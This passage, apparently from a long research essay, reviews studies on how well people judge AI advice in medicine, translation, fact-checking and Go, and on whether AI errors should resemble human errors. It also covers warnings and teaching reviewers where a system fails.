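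When the advice was wrong, people with access to the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times on average, compared with 6.0 for the others. They also looked at the X-ray for longer (5.1 seconds compared with 4.3).

The extra checking made little difference to their answers. Those with the card rejected the wrong advice 56.5% of the time (about 95 of 168 cases), compared with 51.2% (about 86 of 168) for those without it. Han and colleagues don't treat this as an improvement. Some people evidently looked at the right image for longer and still didn't see that the advice was wrong.

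### Flaws planted in the reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning step by step, which gives reviewers more to check. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice when that reasoning is faulty. Each of 800 online workers saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left some explanations intact and planted one of three kinds of error in the others.

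Suppose the picture shows a man taking an umbrella from a stand in a café, and the model concludes that this is wrong. An omission would be leaving out the step that the umbrella belongs to someone else. A contradiction would be stating that it belongs to someone else and later that it belongs to the man. An invented detail might be a sign on the wall that isn't in the picture.

Half of the verdicts matched the answer in the dataset the situations came from, and half were the opposite. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system. The table shows how often they reported an error.

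| Explanation | All verdicts | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Omissions were the hardest to notice. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but to find an omission they have to work out what the argument needs and notice that it's missing. Park and colleagues suggest that readers may also fill in a missing step because it seems too obvious to state. The question may also have lowered the figure, since someone could notice a gap without considering it a factual or logical error.

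AI models also found omissions hardest. Park and colleagues gave the same task to six models, which caught between 30% and 68% of the omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. The share of omissions caught depended on the instructions. It was 31% with a general question about errors and 79% with a description of the possible types of error, which produced no more false alarms. Asking specifically about omissions raised the share to 90%, but it also produced false alarms on half of the sound explanations.

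Omissions were also the most common error in explanations the researchers had not altered, so people may most often encounter the kind of error they are worst at noticing.

People who missed a planted error trusted the system almost as much as people who had read a sound explanation (3.12 compared with 3.23). Trust was only 1.99 among those who reported the error. Noticing the error may have lowered their trust, or people who already disagreed with the verdict may have been quicker to find fault with the reasoning.

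The last two columns of the table suggest that this did happen. People reported 82% of the contradictions when the verdict was wrong and 55% when it was right, but they also reported many more errors in sound explanations when the verdict was wrong. For contradictions, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.5 when the verdict was wrong and 1.9 when it was right, so a wrong verdict did not make people better at telling flawed reasoning from sound. The criterion (c) moved from about 0.8 towards accepting the reasoning when the verdict was right to about 0.2 towards reporting an error when it was wrong. These figures are rough, since 4% is probably only about four people.

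Some of the 27% may have been right, because a wrong verdict must have a flaw somewhere in the reasoning behind it, even if the researchers planted none. But the results suggest that reviewers who like a conclusion will accept a bad argument for it.

### Fluency and length

Fluency can hide an error in machine translation, because the wording gives no sign of the mistake and readers often can't check the original. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

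Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, asked 89 people to rate their trust in a translation system as they read five passages of translated news. The first three translations and the last were good. For the fourth, one group saw another good translation, a second saw a clumsy one, and a third saw a fluent one with the wrong meaning. After each passage, everyone saw a human translation.

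The clumsy translation lowered average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31. The misleading one lowered it by 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change among people who saw a good translation. The researchers had expected misleading translations to lower trust more, because in an earlier experiment people lost more trust after accepting a wrong suggestion than after rejecting one.

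Participants may not have realised that they had been misled. The researchers checked that participants had understood the misleading translation, but not that they had understood the human one. Some of the loss of trust after the clumsy translation was justified, since half of the readers who had understood all the good translations misunderstood it. Trust recovered after the next good translation. The study was a pilot with only one example of each kind of error.

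Long answers with many references may create a similar impression of quality. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had three members of their team rate chatbot answers in three rounds, while two others compared the ratings with the answers. The raters tended to prefer long answers with many references, even when the references were outdated or irrelevant.

In the last round, the team asked about things that didn't exist, such as changes in a made-up UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's Gemini correctly said there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway, and none of the three raters objected.

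This study can suggest what to test, but it can't show how often people overlook such errors. The raters were communication researchers who knew what the study was for, and they complained of being overloaded. The study didn't vary the length of answers while keeping their quality the same, so we can't tell whether length caused the high ratings. Oliveira and colleagues cite research by Steyvers and colleagues, which found that people had more confidence in longer answers even when they were less accurate.

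As with the invented court cases, a reference can help reviewers only if they open it.

### Stated confidence

Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 health professionals for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, and 17 worried that AI would give wrong answers with confidence. One surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes are usually detectable, partly from "the uncertainty in their voice", but that a junior doctor may not feel able to question a confident AI.

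The interviews record opinions, but Park and colleagues tested a similar idea by changing the wording of their explanations. Some contained hedges such as "perhaps", some contained confident phrases such as "without doubt", and some were neutral. People reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. However, the confident wording did not make them trust the system more.

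These percentages seem to include sound explanations as well as flawed ones, because people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed ones on average. Some of the drop could therefore reflect fewer false alarms. But the researchers assigned the wording at random, so people could not use it to tell whether the reasoning was sound.

Stated confidence is useful only if a system is right more often when it sounds sure. The image classifiers described earlier met this condition, since their low confidence scores were a good warning of errors. A reviewer can't assume the same of a chatbot that writes "without doubt", and would have to check whether its confident answers are correct more often than its hesitant ones.

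### Which cues separate right from wrong

A cue helps reviewers only if it is more common in right advice than in wrong advice, or the reverse. Polished writing, length and confident wording are poor cues because a system can add them to any answer, and training that rewards convincing answers encourages this. Clumsy writing is a slightly better cue, because a garbled answer can mislead people even if the system had the right information. But if a system always writes well, reviewers can't use fluency to tell its good advice from its bad advice.

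Contradictions are a better cue, because if two statements can't both be true, at least one of them is wrong. But the recommendation may still be right, as the wolf classifier was about eight of the ten animals, so a contradiction is a good reason to check a recommendation but not always to reject it. Park and colleagues planted errors in the reasoning behind both right and wrong verdicts, so their experiment can't show how often a contradiction in real use means the verdict is wrong.

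Reviewers can test a recommendation more directly by comparing it with the original material. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish to judge 20 Spanish translations of advice about COVID-19. Half of the translations were good enough to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour, and half needed a bilingual person to check them. Participants judged each translation first without help, then with one of four kinds of help.

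Two of the four kinds of help assessed the translation for readers. One highlighted possible errors, and the other gave a short written assessment from a language model. The remaining two let readers compare meanings. One showed a machine translation of the Spanish back into English. The other was a table of questions about the text, with answers from the original English next to answers from the back-translation. For example, if the original said to isolate for ten days and the back-translation said two, the reader would see both numbers side by side.

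Everything except the highlights improved people's decisions, and the table helped more than either the highlights or the written assessment. The highlights and the written assessment led people to change their minds more often, but also to abandon more correct decisions. People who used the table found it the least mentally demanding.

The task was hard even with help. Only 25 of the 73 participants were right more than 70% of the time overall, when guessing would have given 50%. Participants recognised good translations more easily than bad ones. The comparison also depends on a second machine translation, back into English. If that translation reverses the first one's mistake, the English matches the original and the reader sees nothing wrong.

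## What if the strange recommendation is right?

A system that gives better advice than experts must sometimes recommend something they would not have done. A doctor who follows only the advice that matches their own judgement will treat patients as they would have without the system. Festor and colleagues, who tested whether intensive care doctors would stop extreme doses, call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". The system's advice leads to better results on average but is occasionally bad, and doctors don't get enough context to tell when it is bad.

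Suppose a doctor picks the better of two treatments for 80 patients in 100, and a system does so for 90 of the same patients. They disagree about 20 patients, and the system is right about 15 of those. If the doctor always overrules the system, 80 patients get the better treatment, compared with 90 if the doctor always accepts its recommendation. A doctor who could tell when the system was wrong would pick the better treatment for 95. Overruling the system therefore helps only if the doctor is right more often than the system in the cases where the doctor overrules it.

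### Strange moves in Go

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 was so unconventional that professional commentators thought it was a mistake. Hassabis (2026), who led the company, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that the move proved decisive about 100 moves later. Google DeepMind puts the probability of such a move at 1 in 10,000.

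Some of AlphaGo's other moves looked weak because commentators tend to count how many points a player is ahead, while AlphaGo picked moves that maximised its chance of winning by any margin. It would give up points to make a win more likely.

In the fourth game, a strange move by AlphaGo really was a mistake. Lee's move 78 impressed the commentators and disrupted the program's play, according to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016). Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer* (2016) reported that Hassabis called AlphaGo's reply, move 79, a mistake, which the program did not detect until around move 87. At move 79 it still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, so anyone relying on that estimate would have had no warning. Even after the fifth game, Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*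 that one early move had looked like a mistake but could have been a creative new idea.

Stronger programs have made worse mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs could beat it. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring when KataGo failed to protect it. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several programs.

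Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training KataGo on examples of the trap, training it through nine rounds of attack and defence, and changing its type of neural network. All three failed against new attacks. After the nine rounds, a new opponent that needed less than 5% of the defender's computing power beat KataGo in 81% of games at one superhuman setting. Most successful attacks were variations on the same ring, which people find easy to defend against. Another attack led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit.

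These opponents were trained specifically to exploit KataGo, so their win rates don't show how often it would blunder in ordinary games. But their wins show that a program can be far better than any human and still make mistakes an amateur would avoid. If people could veto a program's moves, an amateur could have saved KataGo from the ring, but a commentator might also have blocked AlphaGo's move 37.

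### What clinicians lose by rejecting advice

Two medical experiments show how often experts reject good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 ear specialists and trainees in Seoul to diagnose 100 eardrum images as showing a perforation, fluid behind the eardrum or neither. Three months later, they saw the same images with an AI's diagnoses, 95 of which were correct.

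The AI's diagnosis differed from the clinician's original one in 499 cases. Clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these and were right 95.9% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right only 31.7% of the time. The study's other totals imply that the AI was right in 64 to 69 of those 104 cases.

In Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, 22 specialists looked for early signs of cancer, with and without an AI, in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to the disease. In 16% of all decisions, they gave a wrong answer even though the AI's was right. In interviews afterwards, they often could not give a specific reason for ignoring the AI, and said its advice "did not feel right".

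The table compares the two experiments. For Barrett's oesophagus, a disagreement is any case in which only the AI or only the examiner working without AI was right.

| | Ear diseases | Barrett's oesophagus |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 499 | 310 |
| AI was right | about 445 (89%) | 240 (77%) |
| Right advice that clinicians rejected | about 15% | 64% |
| Wrong advice that clinicians rejected | about 70% | 71% |
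| Correct final answers | 412 | 136 |
| Correct answers if they had always followed the AI | about 445 | 240 |

Both groups rejected about 70% of the wrong advice, so that rate alone would make them look equally good. But the ear clinicians could tell right advice from wrong fairly well (a d′ of about 1.6), while the Barrett's examiners barely could (about 0.2). One possible reason is that the ear clinicians saw the AI's answer three months after giving their own, so they may not have remembered an answer to defend.

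Even the ear clinicians were usually mistaken when they rejected the AI's advice. They rejected only 15% of its correct advice, but the AI gave about eight times as much correct advice as incorrect.

Roser and colleagues suggest that if examiners had trusted the AI blindly, they would have judged around 16% more cases correctly. That figure leaves out the 55 decisions that examiners got right when the AI was wrong. With those included, copying the AI every time would have raised their accuracy from about 74% to 85%, a gain of 11 percentage points.

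### Whether experts reject too much

The ear professors accepted the AI's advice in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. The professors lost very little accuracy by rejecting some of its advice. They ended up right in 59 of their 76 disagreements with the AI, and would have been right in 61 or 62 if they had followed it every time. The AI was right in about 80% of their disagreements but in only about half of the cases where they rejected its advice, so they had some sense of when to doubt it.

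The junior residents did much worse. They were right in 187 of their 236 disagreements, but would have been right in at least 211 if they had always followed the AI. When they rejected its advice, they were right only 17% of the time.

With the AI's help, the professors were still less accurate overall (89.7%) than the senior residents (93.8%). Most of the remaining gap between the professors and the AI came from images that they had originally agreed on and the professors had read correctly. Three months later, the professors misread these images even with the right answer on the screen. Yi and colleagues attribute such changes to normal variation in how the same person reads an image.

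The study probably makes the AI look better than it is. The same two ear specialists labelled the images used to train the AI and those used to test it, and the researchers kept only images on which the two agreed. The AI could therefore learn these specialists' labelling habits, and the test left out the images most open to argument. Only three professors took part, so their results might not hold for others.

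The Barrett's study had just four experts. When an expert was wrong without AI and the AI was right, the expert switched to the right answer in 16 of 57 cases (28%), compared with 70 of 183 (38%) for the other examiners. This gap could easily be due to chance.

### Overconfidence and distrust

People may reject good advice because they think too highly of their own judgement or too little of the machine's. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tried to separate these two causes. They asked American adults to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search online, and most also saw an AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. The estimates were calibrated, so about 80% of the statements the AI rated at 80% were true, and participants knew this.

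People were too sure of themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. When the AI's estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better on average by following it.

To find out why, the researchers compared how people combined the AI's estimate with their own evidence. One simple model expresses both as odds:

final odds = (AI's odds)^b × (odds from own evidence)^c.

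If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources of evidence are independent, b and c should both be 1. The researchers estimated b at 0.8, which means that people gave the AI too little weight, and c at 1.6, which means that they gave their own evidence too much.

Suppose the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true (odds of 4 to 1), while a person's own evidence suggests 30% (3 to 7). Correct weights would give odds of 12 to 7, or a 63% chance, so the person should accept the AI's recommendation. The participants' weights give a 44% chance, so they would reject it.

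Using a more flexible model, the researchers estimated that correcting people's overconfidence would raise their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would raise it by only 0.1 points. So these participants relied too little on the AI mainly because they overrated their own evidence.

This may not explain why doctors reject advice. In earlier research, Agarwal and other colleagues estimated a b of 0.26 and a c of 0.87 for professional radiologists. With those weights, a radiologist in the same position would arrive at 41% and also reject the AI's view, but from distrust rather than overconfidence. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to it. Telling people how accurate the AI is might therefore help radiologists more than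 these fact-checkers.

Under-reliance does more harm as AI improves. The experiment used GPT-4o, which was right about 73% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which was right 86.4% of the time with web access. They predict that people who saw its estimates would be right 83.0% of the time, less often than the model alone. They assume that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024.

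Some of the newer model's apparent mistakes were not mistakes. The researchers checked 20 cases where it contradicted the database's official answer, and in 12 the official answer was wrong or ambiguous.

### When there is no agreed answer

Fact-checkers can go back to the evidence and correct a wrong official answer, but doctors treating sepsis have no agreed best dose to check against. In the simulated ward, doctors who had the same information about a patient chose widely different doses, so a dose that seems strange to one doctor may be what a colleague would have prescribed.

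Festor and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually high or low dose might be better for some patients. If one of the extreme doses had been better than current practice, they would still have counted stopping it as a success.

The patient's outcome doesn't settle whether the recommendation was right either, because patients can die after good treatment and survive bad treatment. Suppose a doctor thinks an unusual dose is equally likely to lower the risk of death from 20% to 17% or to have no effect. If the doctor gives the dose and the patient survives, the chance that it helps rises only from 50% to about 51%. To have a good chance of detecting that reduction, researchers would need a trial with about 2,600 patients on each dose.

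Whether a doctor follows strange advice or rejects it, she learns almost nothing about whether it was good from seeing the patient recover. In Go, by contrast, commentators could see within hours how move 37 turned out.

### What would justify following strange advice

How much evidence a reviewer needs depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that the advice is better than the reviewer's own plan. Following it is worthwhile on average if

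p > harm / (harm + benefit),

where harm is what the patient loses if the advice is worse, and benefit is what the patient gains if it is better. If the two are equal, p only has to exceed 50%. If bad advice would do four times as much harm as good advice would do good, p has to exceed 80%.

The best guide to p is how often the system has been right when it disagreed with people like the reviewer. Its overall accuracy is less useful because it includes easy cases on which everyone agrees. The ear AI was right in 89% of all disagreements, but in about 80% of those with professors. The 80% figure is an average, and it is too high for the cases that seemed most doubtful to the professors, where the AI was right only about half the time.

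Details of the AI's output can also help reviewers decide whether to trust it. The Barrett's system marked suspicious areas on the video with a highlight that sometimes stayed steady and sometimes flickered. The highlight was steady in 82% of the cases where examiners corrected a mistake, but in only 38% of those where they abandoned a right answer. A steady highlight is a better reason to reconsider than a flickering one, at least with this system.

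When doctors don't agree on the right treatment, good results on past data aren't enough to show that a system will help patients. Festor and colleagues cite an alert system for acute kidney injury that performed well on past patients but led to worse outcomes when hospitals used it. Past records are especially weak evidence about unusual doses, because few patients will have received them.

A randomised trial gives better evidence. Following the system's advice changes nothing when it recommends what doctors would have done anyway. If patients do better with its advice, the gain must therefore come from the cases where it recommends something different. But small departures from normal practice might help while extreme ones do harm, and an average would hide this, so researchers would need to report results separately for small and large departures. They would also need to record which advice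 doctors followed, because if doctors rejected every extreme dose, the trial would provide no evidence that such doses are safe.

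## Should AI systems be made to err the way people do?

Developers should remove a system's absurd errors if they can replace them with right answers. Replacing them with the errors people make is harder to justify. Users might trust the system more, but it would be wrong in the same cases as the people who review its advice, so neither could correct the other. How much this matters depends on whether a formula combines the system's answer with the reviewer's, the reviewer has the final say, or nobody reviews the output.

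### The case for human-like errors

In 2021, Kahneman discussed human and machine intelligence with the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. According to AIhub's *#NeurIPS2021 invited talks round-up* (2022), someone had asked Kahneman what a modern Turing test would look like. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if people who exchange written messages with it can't tell it from a human. Kahneman suggested testing for a system that makes the kinds of mistakes people make, but none that people find funny or absurd. He wondered whether there was a finite list of absurd mistakes that researchers could work through.

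*Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) quotes a 1952 BBC interview in which Turing said a machine could deliberately make spelling mistakes to seem more human. Critics have asked why anyone would want a computer that misspells words or gets sums wrong. Kahneman's test, at least as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues interpret it, allows human mistakes but doesn't require them, so a system that made no mistakes would pass.

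Schneier and Sanders propose research on language models that make more human-like mistakes, because institutions already have ways to catch those. Casinos, for example, rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do the same task for too long. They suggest that developers could train such models on human feedback and penalise unintelligible mistakes more heavily than others.

A model could avoid that penalty by learning either the right answer or a wrong answer that makes more sense to the judge. In the earlier filtering example, a system made 50 absurd errors and 50 plausible ones, and 35 of the 100 got past review. If the system gave right answers in place of the absurd errors, 30 errors would get through. If it made plausible errors instead, 60 would.

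Whether existing safeguards are a reason to make AI systems err like people also depends on the safeguard. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction twice, so a slip in one entry shows up as a mismatch whether a clerk or a machine made it. Rotating casino dealers only helps with mistakes caused by fatigue. When the safeguard is a second person's judgement, human-like errors are a disadvantage, because the second person may make the same mistake.

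### The ceiling and the floor

Suppose a person and a machine are each right in 80 cases out of 100. If their errors are unrelated, both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so at least one is right in 96%. A reviewer who chooses between their answers will therefore be right in 64% to 96% of cases, depending on how often the reviewer picks correctly when only one answer is right.

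In general, if q is the share of these disagreements in which the reviewer chooses correctly,

final accuracy = floor + q × (ceiling − floor).

| Errors of the person and the machine | Floor: both right | Ceiling: at least one right | Final accuracy if q is 75% | Final accuracy if q is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always coincide | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Unrelated | 64% | 96% | 88% | 77% |
| Never coincide | 60% | 100% | 90% | 76% |

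If q is 50%, the final accuracy is 80% in every row. A reviewer who picks at random when the two disagree gains nothing from a machine that errs differently, and one who picks correctly less than half the time would do better alone. If the reviewer and the machine make the same errors, they never disagree, so the machine doesn't change the reviewer's accuracy.

An AI that errs the way people do may make a reviewer surer of a wrong answer. The reviewer may not allow for the fact that the AI's recommendation rests partly on the same evidence as their own judgment. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study this "correlation neglect", in which people treat an AI's recommendation as independent of their own information.

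In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that an imperfect AI can make laboratories safer. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI notices 70%, and their errors are unrelated, together they miss only 6%. If the researcher is tired and notices only 50%, the pair misses 15%. Radpour acknowledges that the gain depends on people acting on the AI's warnings, and considers correlated errors the most dangerous kind of failure, such as when people defer to an AI that is wrong.

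The calculation leaves out the harm that false alarms do. Even so, this approach may suit laboratory safety better than most work, because someone who has overlooked an open flame near a solvent will usually recognise the danger once warned.

### How close people came to the ceiling

In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants preferred the human-like aid to the equally accurate reversed one, but the reversed aid improved their accuracy slightly more (p < 0.05). Participants also fell further short of the accuracy ceiling with the reversed aid (p < 0.001).

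The study's published averages give a rough idea of how large these differences were:

| | Human-like aid | Random aid | Reversed aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and aid both right before the advice (floor) | 57% | 47% | 41% |
| At least one right before the advice (ceiling) | 82% | 91% | 98% |
| Person right before the advice | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Person right after the advice | 70% | 70% | 73% |

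People reached about 85% of the human-like aid's ceiling and about 75% of the reversed aid's. The reversed aid had a much higher ceiling because it was right on the questions most people got wrong. On the easy questions, it led some people to abandon right answers.

The aids were right about 75% of the time on average, so people would have done better by copying any of them. People gained more from the reversed aid because it gave them many more chances to correct a mistake.

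The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. They also arranged the errors artificially, so a real system's errors would probably differ less sharply from people's. Developers often have several models that are about equally accurate, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that they could choose among these by how closely each model's errors match people's.

### Combining opinions with a formula

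A formula can also combine a person's and a machine's opinions, so nobody has to choose between them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tested this on 4,800 distorted pictures of things such as bears, boats and ovens. They collected about 29,000 answers from 145 people, who also rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and ran the same pictures through five image classifiers. They then combined the answers of two people, two machines or one of each.

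Their model gives each judge a signal strength, a, which measures how clearly the judge separates the right label from the wrong ones. The correlation ρ measures how far two judges' confidence in the possible labels rises and falls together. For two equally strong judges,

combined strength = a × √(2 / (1 + ρ)).

The correlation was about 0.7 between two people and about 0.4 between a person and a machine. A second person therefore adds about 8% to the strength of the first, while an equally strong machine adds about 20%. The model's formula for unequal judges implies that a machine about 80% as strong as a person would be as useful a second opinion as another person.

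Steyvers and colleagues found that a person paired with a machine beat both two people and two machines only when the person and the machine were about equally accurate. A machine much weaker than the person would be less useful than a second person, and a much stronger machine is better paired with another machine. The researchers conclude that AI advice should be accurate and as independent of human judgement as possible.

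The formula also needs some indication of which opinion to prefer. On the most distorted pictures, mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the formula had only the two labels, and 74.8% when it also had both confidence ratings and could correct for errors that people or machines tended to make with particular labels.

People's errors overlap in medicine too. In a cancer diagnosis experiment described in *Tool and Trainer* (2025), people without AI were right 67.8% of the time individually and 70.5% when they took a majority vote. If their errors had been unrelated, the vote would have been right 75.6% of the time.

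### Physicians and language models

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined physicians' and language models' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases. The physicians had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses through an online training platform. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed their five most probable diagnoses for each case.

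The researchers scored each diagnosis by its place on the list, so that a first choice counted twice as much as a second and three times as much as a third. They gave more weight to sources that had been more accurate on other cases, then added up the scores. Adding one physician's list improved every model's results, even though four of the five models were better than the average physician.

Individual physicians left the right diagnosis off their list in 49% of cases. AI models listed it in 31% to 51% of those cases, depending on the model. When a model missed the right diagnosis, individual physicians listed it 30% to 38% of the time. At least one of the two, physician or model, therefore listed the right diagnosis in about 66% to 76% of cases, compared with 51% for a physician alone and 46% to 66% for a model alone.

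Physicians and models tended to make different wrong diagnoses, which also helped. Suppose a patient has gout. The physician lists infection first and gout second, while the model lists arthritis first and gout second. The two second places together count as much as either first place, so a third opinion that includes gout puts it on top unless that opinion also supports infection or arthritis. If the physician and the model had both listed infection first, infection would have won easily.

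These results may not carry over to a clinic. The platform's editors may have chosen cases for their educational value, which would leave out many routine ones. Zöller and colleagues treat the improvement as an upper limit. The models are also more than two years old. Most importantly, the physicians never saw the models' answers, so the study can't show whether the physicians would have accepted the correct ones.

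### When the machine is much better

People have less to add as machines improve, even if the two still make different errors. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 lay people on questions that tested knowledge, understanding of long texts and the ability to spot deception. The model was right on 68.9% of questions, and the majority's answer was right on 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9%, so combining their answers could have raised accuracy to about 78% at most.

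The best confidence-based rule for choosing between them was right 69.3% of the time, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in this study. The model's confidence was a poor guide because it was often about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. Experts might have added more than these participants did, especially on the specialist questions.

A better measure of an AI's confidence can make human reviewers useful even when they are less accurate than the AI overall. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI and groups of lay people check 1,918 factual sentences from AI-written answers. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the groups' majority answer was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the groups were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the groups' answers for those sentences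 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

If this AI had found the same sentences difficult as people did, handing those sentences to people would have gained nothing. For the handover to help, some of the AI's errors had to be on sentences that people could judge correctly, and its confidence had to indicate which ones, but the errors didn't have to be strange.

### Which errors suit which use

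When a formula combines independent opinions, developers should prefer a machine whose errors differ from people's, provided the machine is about as accurate as the people. An absurd error does little damage in a vote if nobody else makes it. Users' trust also matters less, because nobody has to decide whether to follow the machine.

When a reviewer has the final say, the best kind of error depends on how well the reviewer can choose between their own answer and the machine's. Reviewers often choose poorly. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without access. The physicians evidently could have gotten useful information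 from the model but mostly didn't.

Reviewers did better on a legal task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examines how people check whether a case meets the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with an AI assistant were generally more accurate than either people or the assistant alone. They followed some of the assistant's wrong recommendations but caught most. One possible reason is that they had a specific requirement to check each time, whereas a diagnosis involves weighing many uncertain signs at once.

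Errors unlike people's are worth having if reviewers can check the machine's answer against something other than their own first impression. If they can't, human-like errors may keep them from abandoning right answers, but the machine will also correct fewer of their mistakes. Giving these reviewers a way to check would help more than making the errors more human-like, which leaves them unable to check.

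If nobody reviews the output, only the number of errors and the harm they do matter, whether or not the errors are absurd.

Schneier and Sanders' point about existing safeguards is stronger here, because some of those safeguards operate after the decision. Suppose a hospital's software orders supplies without anyone's approval. If it orders 10,000 pairs of gloves instead of 1,000, the supplier may ring to check, because clerks sometimes add a zero, but the supplier has no reason to query an order for 1,000 pairs of a type that nobody at the hospital uses. The hospital could make the software's mistakes more like a clerk's, but it would be simpler to have the software reject any item the hospital has never ordered. This is closer to Schneier and Sanders' other proposal, to build new safeguards around the mistakes that machines make.

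## What can reviewers and institutions do besides judging plausibility?

The most reliable alternative is a check that doesn't depend on how plausible a recommendation looks, as when mathematicians have a computer check a proof. Most medical and legal advice has no such check. Institutions can still warn reviewers about errors, teach them where a system fails, change how its advice appears on the screen and test reviewers with planted errors. Experiments suggest that some of these measures help, but often not enough to undo the harm that wrong advice does.

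Some of these measures only make reviewers more suspicious of advice in general, while others help them tell good advice from bad.

### Warnings

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 university students to play clinicians diagnosing a made-up disease. Each tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour showed whether the patient had the disease. An AI labelled 60 samples positive or negative. It was wrong about all ten samples with 40% dark cells and right about the other 50.

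Vicente and Matute told one group of students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third nothing about its accuracy. On the first five samples that the AI got wrong, the groups did about equally well. On the next five, the uninformed students made more mistakes than before, and significantly more than the group told about the 20% error rate. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy, but the two informed groups did not differ significantly.

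The uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate at 22% on average, closer to the true 17% than the estimates of either informed group (27% and 35%). But they still followed its wrong advice, so knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong did not protect them.

In a second experiment, people who got no warning repeated the AI's bias even after the researchers had switched the AI off. A general warning about AI errors and biases made people less likely to pick up the bias. A third experiment added a group that worked without AI. The warning gave some protection, but people who had the AI's help still made more errors than those who worked alone.

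These participants could see the right answer by looking at the cells, so a warning could help just by making them look. A radiologist who looks again at an ambiguous scan may see nothing new. The main measure in the first experiment covered only the samples that the AI got wrong, so it doesn't show whether the warning also made people reject good advice. Vicente and Matute cite earlier experiments by Kim and Song in which people who were told either an AI's error rate or its accuracy accepted fewer of its recommendations than people who were told neither.

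### Teaching where a system fails

The researchers could have given the students a more useful warning by telling them which samples the AI got wrong. Suppose a system gets ten of 100 cases wrong, and eight of those errors are among the 20 cases whose notes contain abbreviations. A reviewer who checks 20 cases at random will find about two errors, while one who checks the 20 with abbreviations will find eight.

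A system's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, found that people learned this boundary accurately when a short rule described it, the system failed every time the rule applied, and each case had few features. They then made better decisions with the system's help. A clinician could soon learn that a system misjudges oxygen readings near 95%, but would find it much harder to learn that the system sometimes picks the wrong antibiotic for patients with a certain combination of age, allergies and earlier prescriptions.

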